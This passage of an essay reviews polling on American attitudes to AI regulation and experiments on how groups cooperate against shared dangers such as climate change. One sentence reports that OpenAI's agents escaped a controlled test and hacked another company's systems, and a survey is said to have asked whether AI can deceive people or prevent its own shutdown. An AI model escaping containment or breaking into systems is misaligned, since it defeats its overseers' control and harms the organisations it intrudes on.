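Politicians don't do much better. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. Two weeks later, the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 49% trusted neither. The gap is more likely to come from a difference in the questions than from a real change in two weeks. In the AP-NORC poll, 17% chose none of those three answers, compared with 6% in the later poll, so the polls probably offered different options to people without a preference.

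Bryson Gillette's respondents most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Companies came fourth, but half of the respondents expected them to develop AI that matches human experts, with minimal safeguards.

People also disagree about which level of government should take the lead on AI. In the Annenberg survey, only 52% wanted it to be the federal government rather than the states. A bill with broad support in principle can therefore lose much of that support once it names a regulator.

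### Opinion since 2023

Public caution about AI predates the 2026 headlines. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank whose director argues that harmful AI development is not inevitable, had YouGov survey 1,001 voters. According to Vox, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. The 55% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll doesn't show that support has dropped since then, because the institute's survey covered voters rather than all adults and offered a different choice.

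*Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reported a YouGov poll for The Economist in May. AP-NORC's figure in September 2026 was lower, at 64%, but it came from a different kind of sample, so the seven-point gap is poor evidence that people had become less concerned.

A question repeated in the same form is a better guide. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought that AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Most of the others said that it did equal amounts of harm and good, and only 9% thought that it did more good.

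The share of adults aged 18 to 29 who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, the sharpest rise of any age group.

Quinnipiac found a similar rise. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, which is only just outside sampling error if both polls were about the same size.

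Public opinion about AI changed little after the events of summer 2026. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and the warnings from Anthropic followed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, slightly fewer than in March. Demand for regulation also barely changed. In February and March, 65% in the Annenberg survey said the government had done too little, and about two-thirds said much the same in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

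### How firmly people hold these views

Perhaps people give cautious answers about AI because a pollster asked, and would forget the subject or change their minds if caution meant giving anything up. If so, politicians could safely ignore the polls. This objection is partly about salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or rank their concerns.

The best evidence for the belief that people will never change their behaviour comes from the midterm elections of November 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported on a poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The question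 assumed a crackdown on some industry, so the answers show which industries people dislike, not how strongly they want one restrained.

In exit polls, however, the data centres that AI companies rely on were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Both results can be right. A voter who cares most about prices and third most about data centres would not be counted among people whose main reason was data centres, but would be counted among those who considered them a major factor.

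Voters also acted on their views in local ballot contests about data centres. They took the side opposed to development in 40 of 41 contests, approving 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them and rejecting 13 that would have helped developers.

Those votes are strong evidence about data centres but weaker evidence about AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%. Distrust of AI and its industry accounted for 13%, and utility bills for 10%. In March, Quinnipiac had given opponents a list of three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs. People readily accept a reason that a pollster suggests, so open answers are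 probably a better guide to what was already on their minds.

The level of opposition also depends on how the question is asked. In March, 65% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. The Annenberg survey, taken at about the same time, counted neutral answers and found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Counting neutral answers seems to have reduced opposition far more than support, which suggests that some of the opposition was mild.

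It matters that AI is a low priority for most voters, because opponents of regulation care a great deal about it. Leading the Future, a political network with money from Silicon Valley investors, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Its backers have far more money at stake in AI rules than a typical voter does.

#### Knowledge

Most people know little about how AI works. The Rutgers researchers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%. Guessing would have done about as well if "accurate" and "inaccurate" were the only answers. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

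Bryson Gillette tested survey respondents on what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 79% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. This suggests that caution does not come from ignorance. However, the test included questions on whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. People who already find AI alarming are more likely to answer yes to both, which raises their scores.

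Quinnipiac asked people to rate their own knowledge, which avoids that problem but counts overconfident people as well informed. Half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Bryson Gillette also found that people who called themselves advanced or expert were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%. Better-informed people may well have stronger views in both directions, but neither survey suggests that worry about AI would disappear if the public knew more.

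#### Party loyalty

People with weak opinions often follow their party's leaders. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Even so, 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and the same share in the October poll said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it. In the Annenberg survey, conducted before the summer's warnings, 53% of Republicans wanted more regulation.

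In the Rutgers surveys, confidence in AI differed by party. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, after Trump's return to office, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation. Support for regulation seems more stable than general feelings about AI, although only a study that questioned the same people twice could show how many had changed their minds.

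#### What people would give up

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed them. This is weak evidence that people would give up something they want for safety, because 77% in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop. The Axios Harris question about getting AI right "even if it means slower progress" has the same weakness.

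Many people value AI, so a slowdown could require them to give up something they value. In the October poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, even though 57% called it bad for society. More than half of the Annenberg sample expected it to help medical research. Pollsters could pose a harder question by asking whether people would accept a five-year delay to a new cancer drug, or lower pension returns, in exchange for a slowdown.

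Public First came closest to asking such a question when it set a pause against "significant benefits". Americans still preferred the pause, by 48% to 31%, but no longer by a majority.

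## How groups cooperate when they share a danger

People who tell a pollster that they would accept slower AI give up nothing by saying so. Experimenters can test willingness more directly by giving people real money, threatening to take it away, and seeing how much they will pay to protect it. In the free-rider experiments that Marwell and Ames reported in 1981, players paid towards a shared benefit. Later experimenters had players pay to prevent a shared loss, which is closer to technological risk.

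### Six players and a target of 120 euros

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the best-known game of this kind. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which has to reach €120 by the end. A fair share is €2 a round, or €20 in total. If the group reaches the target, the players keep whatever they haven't paid in, and the experimenters spend the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group falls short, the players lose all their remaining money with probability *p*. Players never get their contributions back.

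Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk. Five of the ten reached the target when the risk was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

This result is weaker evidence for the unwillingness belief than it looks, because two of the three risk levels hardly test it. If all six players pay their share, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps €40 with probability 1 − *p*, which is worth €36 on average when *p* is 0.1, so it was sensible for a group to ignore the target at that level of risk. When *p* is 0.5, the two outcomes are worth the same on average. The players clearly lose by failing only when *p* is 0.9, where paying nothing leaves each with an average of €4, and half of the groups still failed at that level.

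The groups that failed came close to the €120 target before losing the rest of their money, so "unwilling to pay" describes them poorly. Groups in this game often fail in the last rounds, when each player hopes that somebody else will close the gap. With only ten groups at each risk level, the true success rate at a risk of 0.9 could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 80%.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 0.9 version under the original rules, then gave players unequal starting sums of €20 to €60. In both this study and *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, which also had unequal players, the poorer players contributed more than their share, so a group that reaches its target may still have split the cost unfairly.

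Groups did much better in a similar game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), where nine of ten reached a target of $120. A group that fell short was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money, the same average loss as a 0.9 probability of losing all of it. But unlike Milinski's players, these players could also tell each other what they intended to pay.

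### When pessimism fulfils itself

A version of the game with a single round makes it easier to see how much depends on what players expect of each other. Each of the six gives either €20 or nothing, so the group reaches €120 only if all six give. Suppose one player is risk-neutral, meaning that she compares her options by their average payoff. She thinks there is a probability *q* that the other five will give the remaining €100.

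If she gives, she has €20 left. With probability *q* the group succeeds and she keeps it. With probability 1 − *q* the group fails, and she keeps it only with probability 1 − *p*. If she gives nothing, the group is sure to fail, and she keeps her €40 with probability 1 − *p*. So giving pays when

20*q* + 20(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) > 40(1 − *p*).

Dividing by 20 and multiplying out the left side turns this into 1 − *p* + *pq* > 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *pq* > 1 − *p*, or

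*q* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Risk of loss (*p*) | Average payoff if nobody gives | Payoff if all give | Confidence in the others that makes giving pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | €4 | €20 | More than 1/9 (11%) |
| 0.75 | €10 | €20 | More than 1/3 (33%) |
| 0.6 | €16 | €20 | More than 2/3 (67%) |
| 0.5 | €20 | €20 | None is enough |
| 0.1 | €36 | €20 | None is enough |

Suppose that all six players put the chance of the others giving at 30%. When *p* is 0.9, that is more than enough for all six to give, so the group succeeds and their pessimism proves mistaken. When *p* is 0.6, it is too low, so all six keep their money and the group fails, which seems to confirm their pessimism. Yet with *p* still at 0.6, the same six people would have given and succeeded if they had put the chance at 70%. Their failure is a self-fulfilling prophecy of the kind Hirschman described, because only their expectations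 differ between these last two cases.

At 0.5 or below, expectations make no difference. A player who is certain that the others will give still gains nothing by joining them, so the failure is caused by the stakes, and making everyone more optimistic wouldn't prevent it. Pessimism is self-fulfilling only when the danger is grave enough that a player gains by giving if the others give, and people's confidence is below the level in the last column.

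The 11% is the player's confidence that all five of the others will give. If the player thinks that each of them is equally likely to give, independently of the rest, that probability has to be above about 64% when *p* is 0.9 and above 92% when it is 0.6. In a group of fifty with the same stakes per person, the 64% rises to 96%. Someone can therefore think each of her neighbours is fairly likely to give and still be right to expect a plan that needs all of them to fail.

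Few real plans need everyone to contribute. If the others might give more to cover a missing share, the plan can still succeed after one refusal, but players are again tempted to free ride, since a player whose share somebody else has covered keeps €40 instead of €20. The assumption that players are risk neutral matters less. A player who dislikes gambling would need less confidence in the others to contribute, because keeping the money is the bigger gamble.

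### A danger whose edge nobody can find

Players in Milinski's experiment knew that €120 would avert the danger, but nobody knows exactly how much carbon dioxide would trigger the collapse of an ice sheet. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the effect of such uncertainty on 400 students, in groups of ten, at the University of Magdeburg.

Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The players first proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge of their own, then chose how many chips to buy.

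When the players knew that the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one person in each bought far fewer chips than he or she had pledged. When the players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, none of the ten groups made itself safe. These groups proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold (an average of 166 chips, compared with 152) but bought about half as many (77, compared with 151).

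The players still didn't behave as pure free riders. About 70% bought some chips, most often the ten cheap ones. They did what was easy and no more, which is roughly what pessimists expect of people facing climate change.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how narrow the range has to be before groups cooperate. If all ten players are on course to buy enough chips to be safe wherever the threshold lies, a player who buys one expensive chip fewer saves €1 and gives up her own €0.05 return, for a gain of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, the missing chip raises the probability of disaster by 1/*R*, which costs her €15/*R* on average. She loses by holding back as long as 15/*R* is more than 0.95, which means the range is narrower than about 15.8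 chips. The theory therefore implies that groups can cooperate when the range is 10 chips and will fail to cooperate when it is 20.

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups out of 10 certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

The results in the first and last rows are identical to those in the 2012 paper, so they probably come from the same groups and don't count as a replication. The three rows between them are new, and they fit the theory closely.

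The last column counts against explaining failed promises by human nature, because the players in all five rows came from the same student population, played for the same stakes and faced the same average threshold. Someone who had met only the players in the top row would think students remarkably honest, while someone who had met only those in the bottom row would conclude that students say one thing and do another.

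In the 2025 experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, uncertainty about the threshold also reduced cooperation. When players knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, three of ten groups paid in $120, the average threshold, compared with nine of ten when players knew it was $120. Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through that the threshold was within 10% of $120, and seven of those ten paid enough. That is encouraging, but with so few groups the difference between seven and three may be due to chance. When a vaguer warning placed the threshold within 30% of $120, only four groups paid enough.

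The same team's larger experiment shows that groups can fail to avert a shared danger even when they know exactly how much they must pay, if the amount is high. For *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five. When the players knew the threshold and it required half of their money, all 25 groups reached it. When it required three-quarters, only 64% did. Uncertainty also mattered less at the lower amount than earlier experiments had suggested. With an uncertain threshold, 80% of groups paid the average amount needed when it was half of their money, compared with 28% when it was three-quarters.

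Hurlstone and colleagues point out that players contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with none, which is a reason to mention thresholds even when scientists can't locate them. Barrett and Dannenberg don't expect science to remove much of the uncertainty, and instead recommend treaties that change the incentives, for example by restricting trade with countries that don't join.

### Giving if others give

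The calculations so far assume that players care only about their own money, but many don't. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, looked for conditional cooperation, which means contributing to a common good if one expects others to contribute too. People who are simply asked about this can exaggerate without losing anything, so they used a method in which exaggerating costs players money. Each player filled in a table stating how much she would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from nothing to everything they had. Any line of the table could then determine what she actually paid.

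The game lasted one round, so nobody could gain by building a reputation, and a selfish player would have offered nothing however much the others gave. About a third of the players offered nothing in every case, and half of all players offered more when the others gave more. The study included only 44 students in Zurich, so the exact shares are only rough, but later experimenters have found the same mixture of types many times.

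Olson's argument describes the first kind of player well. For the second kind, the important question is what the neighbours will do, and a gloomy answer is enough to turn a contributor into someone who behaves like a free rider. (Whether people judge their neighbours correctly is a separate matter.)

A mixture of people who match what others give and people who never give also helps to explain why cooperation tends to decay when a group plays repeatedly. Suppose that four people in a group of six give whatever the average member gave in the previous round, and the other two never give. If the four start with €12 each, the average over all six is €8, so they give €8 in the second round, then €5.33, €3.56 and, in the fifth round, €2.37. Someone who joined in the fifth round would see the group giving almost nothing and could easily conclude that nobody cared, although the four had not become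 greedier and would have kept giving €12 indefinitely in a group of their own kind.

### Punishment and talk

Experimenters can stop this decay by letting players punish each other. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), players could see what the others had contributed and then pay to reduce someone else's earnings. They punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further a free rider fell below the group's standard. A selfish player would never do this, since punishing costs money and brings nothing back. Contributions rose sharply because potential free riders could now expect to be punished.

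Punishment by other players works like the fine on the households around the lake, except that no government imposes it. It raises the same difficulty, since each player would prefer that someone else pay for the punishing. Anger at free riders seems to overcome this in a small group where everyone can see who paid what, but an angry household in Ohio can't do much about a power station on another continent.

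Groups can also cooperate better when their members announce what they plan to contribute. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and others in which software set the payments for the first three rounds of a climate game. Three members of each group had to pay the maximum, while the other three paid nothing and so were left richer. When the players then chose their own payments, the richer half still paid much less. In other groups the players could announce how much they planned to pay in total, and these groups avoided disaster far more often. The richer players used the announcements to promise that they would make up for their head start, and the poorer players believed them.

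*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups playing a game did better when their members could tell each other how they felt and how they thought things were going, even if the members came from different cultures. Committed free riders ignored the messages, but the messages kept players who were already inclined to contribute from giving up when their group had fallen behind. The study suggests that climate negotiators may get further by drawing on existing goodwill than by trying to convert sceptics.

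Barrett and Dannenberg's students could also talk, but with a threshold between 100 and 200 chips they still failed to avoid the danger. They used their pledges to get each other to spend more, and 82% then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Talking seems to help most when there is an outcome that nobody wants to abandon once everyone expects it, and much less when people gain by breaking their promises.

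### A quarter of the group

All of these games are a hard test of cooperation because nearly everybody has to contribute. Some social changes can start with far fewer people. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired players at random and showed both the same photograph of a face. They earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always typed the same alternative name.

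In the five groups where these confederates made up at most 21% of the players, they failed, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, they won over between 72% and 100% of the other players. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues say they don't expect the 25% figure to be universal, though campaigners like to quote it as a law of social change. Their model gives lower figures when people have shorter memories and somewhat higher ones when people are attached to the old way. Other researchers have proposed figures from 10% to 40%.

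A naming convention also differs in kind from a common good. Once most players use the new name, those who hold out lose money, so they switch out of self-interest. On the lake, if a committed quarter of the households installed filters, the rest would have no new reason to do the same. The experiment is better evidence about social norms, such as whether people regard a practice as shameful, than about who will pay for a filter.

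In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola said that a group at 24% sees little effect and can't know how close it is to the threshold, so its members may give up just before they would have succeeded. Slow progress therefore isn't proof of failure, but it isn't a reason for optimism either, because a movement that will never reach its threshold also sees little effect.

### What crowds do in an emergency

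Sociologists who study real disasters say it is a myth that people panic en masse and trample each other, as disaster films usually show. It is reasonable to suspect that people would behave worse in a disaster than in a laboratory game, because their lives are in danger and players risk only a few euros.

In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), the American sociologist Enrico Quarantelli argued that people panic, fleeing without regard for others, when they think they are about to be trapped, feel powerless to prevent it, and believe they are on their own. Those conditions seldom occur together. Over the following decades, he and his colleagues at the Disaster Research Center, which he co-founded in 1963, found that such flight was rare in fires, floods and earthquakes. Survivors more often searched for relatives, helped strangers and organised rescues before the emergency services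 arrived. A more common mistake than panic was doing too little, because people did not at first believe the alarm.

In *Everyone for themselves?* (2009), the social psychologist John Drury and his colleagues Cocking and Reicher interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies. Survivors who had felt a bond with the rest of the crowd described more help and less selfish behaviour than those who had not. Drury argues that strangers help each other because a common danger gives them a shared identity. They begin to think of the crowd as "us", so they care what happens to the others and expect the others to care about them. If he is right, an emergency makes people more willing to help and more confident that others will help.

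Interviews have weaknesses. Researchers can't interview the dead, survivors may prefer to remember kindness, and someone who pushed past others may not mention it. People may also have felt a bond with strangers because those strangers helped them, rather than the bond leading to the help. Still, the findings agree across many kinds of disaster, and they are strong evidence against the idea that danger makes people selfish. They provide less evidence about whether cooperation lasts, since most of these emergencies were over within minutes or hours.

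### The spring of 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people across the United States changed their habits within weeks. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count customer visits to more than 2.25 million businesses. Visits fell by 60% between the beginning of March and the week of 12 April.

Lockdown orders, which most people would guess caused the fall in customer visits, explained only about 7 of the 60 percentage points. Visits roughly halved once an order came in, but the virus was spreading at the same time, and it both frightened customers and led officials to issue orders. Goolsbee and Syverson, two economists at the University of Chicago, separated the two effects by comparing businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were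 under a stay-at-home order while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, were not, yet visits fell sharply in both states.

Other details support the conclusion that fear caused most of the fall in visits. Visits started to fall before most of the orders took effect, and fell further where more people had died. Customers also switched from the busiest shops to quieter ones in the same trade. Visits fell by only about 8% when the orders began, and rose by only about 5% when governments lifted them.

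However, the other 53 points were not all free choice, so it is safer to describe them as happening "without a legal order to stay at home" than as "voluntary". The method subtracts anything that affected both sides of a border equally, so the 53 points would include the effects of national health warnings and many decisions by large employers. An order in Illinois may also have alarmed people in Iowa, in which case the orders' true effect was larger than 7 points.

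The pandemic is strong evidence against the claim that people won't change their habits in response to danger. It is weaker evidence that they will make sacrifices for one another, because people who stayed at home were protecting themselves. Syverson explained in Chicago Booth's *Algorithms and AI Can Make Hiring More Diverse*, a digest that also covers the pandemic study, that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves. They don't take into account much of the harm they would do by infecting others, so he still saw a sound economic case for restrictions beyond the precautions people choose.

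People became less cautious after April, and visits had partly recovered by the middle of May. Petherick and colleagues, in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours and hypothesized pandemic fatigue* (2021), followed surveys from 14 countries through 2020 and found that people gradually kept less distance from each other but wore masks more. Keeping away from friends means giving something up every day, whereas wearing a mask takes little effort and soon becomes a habit. Some of the relaxation was reasonable, because people learned which activities carried little risk, and from 2021 vaccines made infection much less dangerous for most of them.

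### Slow and invisible dangers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a person who stayed at home in April 2020 was safer that same week, even if nobody else did. With most technological risks, one person's restraint does almost nothing for their own safety. They depend on other people's restraint, so their confidence that others will act matters far more than it did in the pandemic.

Delay raises the confidence a player needs in the others in the single-round game. Suppose she would lose her money only some years from now, and a euro lost then counts for a fraction *d* of a euro today. Every *p* in the calculation becomes *dp*, so the confidence she needs rises to (1 − *dp*)/(*dp*). If she discounts the future by 3% a year, she needs 11% confidence in the others when a 90% danger is immediate and 49% when it is ten years away. At twenty years, no amount of confidence is enough. The same six people,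 with the same trust in each other, could therefore save themselves from an immediate danger but fail against an identical one twenty years away. This is only an illustration, since it leaves out any concern for other people or for children who would live through the loss.

Doubt about a danger reduces cooperation, just as delay does. A player who is told the risk is 90% but privately puts it at 50% will keep her money, whatever she expects the others to do. Local death counts corrected such doubts about Covid every day in 2020, but nothing comparable corrects doubts about greenhouse gases, which are invisible and whose worst effects are decades away. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that climate tipping points are too uncertain and seem too abstract to be a good way to trigger action or set goals.

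Better warnings would help, but they may come too late. Hurlstone and colleagues found that players responded strongly only when a warning placed the threshold within about 10% of its true position. They doubt that scientists could locate a climate threshold that precisely until the climate was already very close to it, when there might be too little time left to avoid crossing it.

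## Whether people misjudge how willing others are

In the one-round game with six players, a group could fail only because its members had too little confidence in one another. Outside the laboratory, people also have to guess what others will do, and may guess wrong. Nearly all the research on this concerns climate change. It finds that people underestimate how many others say they support action, but it is less clear that they underestimate how many would pay for it.

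Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people misjudge what most others privately think. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, give the example of college students who think that heavy drinking is more common and more popular among their fellow students than it is. Researchers measure such errors by asking people for their own views, then asking them to guess how many others share those views. If 70% say they hold a view and the average guess is 45%, the gap is 25 percentage points. The method relies on people reporting their own views accurately, and most of the dispute is about whether they do.

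### A gap in 125 countries

The largest study of this kind is the Global Climate Change Survey. The Gallup World Poll interviewed 129,902 people in 125 countries for it in 2021 and 2022, by telephone or face to face. Interviewers asked whether respondents would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then how many out of 100 other people in their country would do the same.

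Worldwide, 69% said they would contribute 1%, a figure also cited in Carbon Brief's interview with the researchers, *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*. Another 6% would give a smaller share, and 26% would give nothing. On average, people guessed that 43% of others would contribute 1%, which was 26 points too low. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries, although in one of them the difference could have been due to chance. A larger share, 89%, said that their national government should do more.

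The share of people willing to give 1% of their income ranged from 30% to 93% between countries. It averaged 62% in the richest fifth of countries and 78% in the poorest fifth. The 69% figure leaves out people who said they didn't know or refused to answer.

In the United States, Sparkman and colleagues asked 6,119 adults in spring 2021 to estimate national support for four climate policies. They compared the guesses with polls from the same year that used the same policy descriptions and the same survey company, so the gap can't come from a difference in wording. Between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low on each question. Two-thirds of Americans supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, for example, but the average guess was 37%. (For a requirement that all electricity be renewable by 2035, the published figures for support, guesses and the gap don't agree with one another,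 so one of them is probably a misprint.)

The error hardly varied with education. Respondents with a doctorate underestimated support by 27 points, and those who had never finished high school by 28. People were no more accurate about their own state than about the whole country. Republicans gave lower estimates than Democrats, but even Democrats thought that only a minority supported each policy.

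It is harder to explain why supporters of a policy would underestimate its popularity. People tend to assume that others agree with them, so supporters should guess too high. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) considers two possible causes. Opponents of climate policy may mix mainly with each other, and the media may give their views disproportionate attention. Mixing mainly with each other would explain why opponents guess too low, but supporters who did the same should overestimate support. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that people's impressions may also lag behind changes in opinion, especially if no new law has made the change visible.

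### Guesses that drift towards the middle

Some or all of the gap might come from how people estimate percentages on any topic. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to answer near 50%. If the true figure is 80%, there is also more room to guess too low than too high. People with no bias against their neighbours would therefore still underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities.

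Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, found this pattern in a survey of 3,653 people in 11 countries. On average, respondents underestimated the share of their compatriots who think humans are at least partly responsible for climate change. The gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. Respondents also overestimated the small share who think the climate isn't changing. In China, 23% of people said human activity was the main cause and 64% said it was one of several causes. Respondents there overestimated the first group by about 17 points and underestimated the second by about 29. Both groups accept that humans are changing the climate, so pessimism about other people doesn't explain these two errors well.

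A preprint, *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, tested the statistical explanation with 5,081 participants across five experiments. Participants underestimated broad support for climate action, as in earlier studies, but overestimated how many people donate to climate causes or engage in climate politics. The way people ordinarily estimate proportions could account for both errors. A researcher behind a study covered in Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* likewise said that people are simply poor at estimating, and denied that the gap was due to "ignorance or bias".

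However, drift towards 50% can't account for all of the published figures. The last column of the table shows what the average guess would be if half of the respondents knew the true figure and the other half said 50%. The last three rows come from *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024), an American study that led to the global survey.

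| View or behaviour | Actual share who report it (%) | Average guess (%) | Guess if half knew and half said 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would give 1% of income (125 countries) | 69 | 43 | 59.5 |
| Support wind and solar power on public land (US) | 80 | 43 | 65 |
| Support a carbon tax (US) | 67 | 37 | 58.5 |
| Support a Green New Deal (US) | 66 | 38 | 58 |
| Think Americans should try to fight global warming (US) | 79 | 61 | 64.5 |
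| Try to fight global warming (US) | 62 | 51 | 56 |
| Regularly use greener alternatives to their car (US) | 51 | 41 | 50.5 |

Drift alone could produce the fifth row if about 62% of respondents had no idea and said 50%, and the sixth row if about 92% did. It could not produce the first four rows, even if every respondent said 50%, because guesses that move from 69% towards 50% never reach 43%. It also could not produce the last row, where the true figure is already almost exactly 50%.

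The statistical account is consistent with these cases if uncertain people start from a figure below 50%. Sparkman and colleagues did find that guesses clustered around 25% as well as 50%. But this doesn't explain why people with little information assume that a climate policy is unpopular, and the most obvious explanation is that they are pessimistic about other people.

### When the guess may be nearer the truth

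A more serious objection is that respondents may have exaggerated their own willingness, so the low guesses could be more accurate than the self-reports. Saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to acting. In US climate surveys, about half of respondents have said they would sign a petition about global warming, but only 15% had signed one in the past year. Some of the others may never have been asked, so the difference doesn't prove that they were insincere. Still, signing a petition takes a minute, whereas giving 1% of an $80,000 household income means giving $800 a year. Polls that state the cost of climate policy as a monthly dollar charge tend to find low willingness to pay, and it falls further as the charge rises.

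The wording of the global survey leaves it open to this objection. In the second question, respondents estimated how many people *are willing* to contribute, not how many would say they are, and they received no reward for a correct answer. Someone who expected 69 people to say yes and 43 to pay could have answered 43 without misjudging anyone.

Andre and colleagues were more careful in the American study, where they asked participants how many people had *stated* that they try to fight global warming. They offered a $1 bonus for a guess within three points of the true figure on a randomly chosen question, so anyone who thought that others exaggerate had a reason to allow for it. Even so, 67% of participants guessed too low. The average gap was 11 points, much smaller than the 26 in the global survey, though the questions also differed in other ways.

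In an American sample, people who said they would contribute 1% of their income gave 43% more to a climate charity than people who said they wouldn't. This shows that the first group is more generous, but not that anyone in it would pay 1% of their income every month. An online survey in the United States, conducted without interviewers, found about the same share willing to pay as the global survey did there, so politeness towards interviewers is less likely to explain the answers.

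The best evidence that people underestimate each other's generosity comes from an experiment in which Andre and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to divide $450 between themselves and atmosfair, a charity that offsets carbon emissions. The average donation was $225. The researchers later asked other Americans to guess this average, with a reward for accuracy. The average guess was $128, and 86% guessed too low. A tendency to guess near the middle of the range can't explain this, because the middle was $225, the correct answer.

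But nearly everyone who chose to give $225 gave up nothing, because the researchers carried out the decisions of only 25 participants, drawn at random. The money was also a windfall, which people may give away more freely than their wages. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* found the opposite error for actual donors, with participants overestimating how many there were. Andre and colleagues also found that Americans were accurate or slightly too optimistic about how many others engage in climate politics or buy green electricity.

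These results are compatible if people underestimate how many others say or do common things and overestimate how many do uncommon ones. They don't support the claim that only a misunderstanding keeps people from making large sacrifices. Someone who says that most people don't care about climate change is probably wrong, but someone who says that most people won't do much about it voluntarily may well be right.

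The objection matters less when the remedy is a law. A voter who supports a carbon tax wouldn't have to pay it alone, so telling a pollster she supports it is closer to what she would actually have to do than a promise to donate is. Politicians' and their staff's guesses about public support may then matter most. Sparkman and colleagues cite a study in which many US congressional staffers underestimated public support in their own districts for limits on carbon pollution.

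### Telling people the true figure

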